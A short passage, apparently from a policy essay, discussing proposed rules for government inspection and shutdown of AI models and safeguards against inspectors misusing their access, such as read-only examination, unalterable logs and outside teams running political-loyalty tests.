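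Anthropic's draft limits this power by allowing only the Commerce Department to seek a halt, and only through a federal judge in Washington. Senate negotiators have also discussed a role for the courts. Judges would be a good check on a political attempt to shut down a model but would do little to stop an official from quietly misusing information during an inspection.

The best safeguard against inspectors misusing their access is to let them examine a model without being able to change it, and to keep a record of everything they do that neither they nor the company can alter. A second team from outside the government should also run some of the loyalty tests, because a government inspector might be reluctant to check whether the model favours the president.
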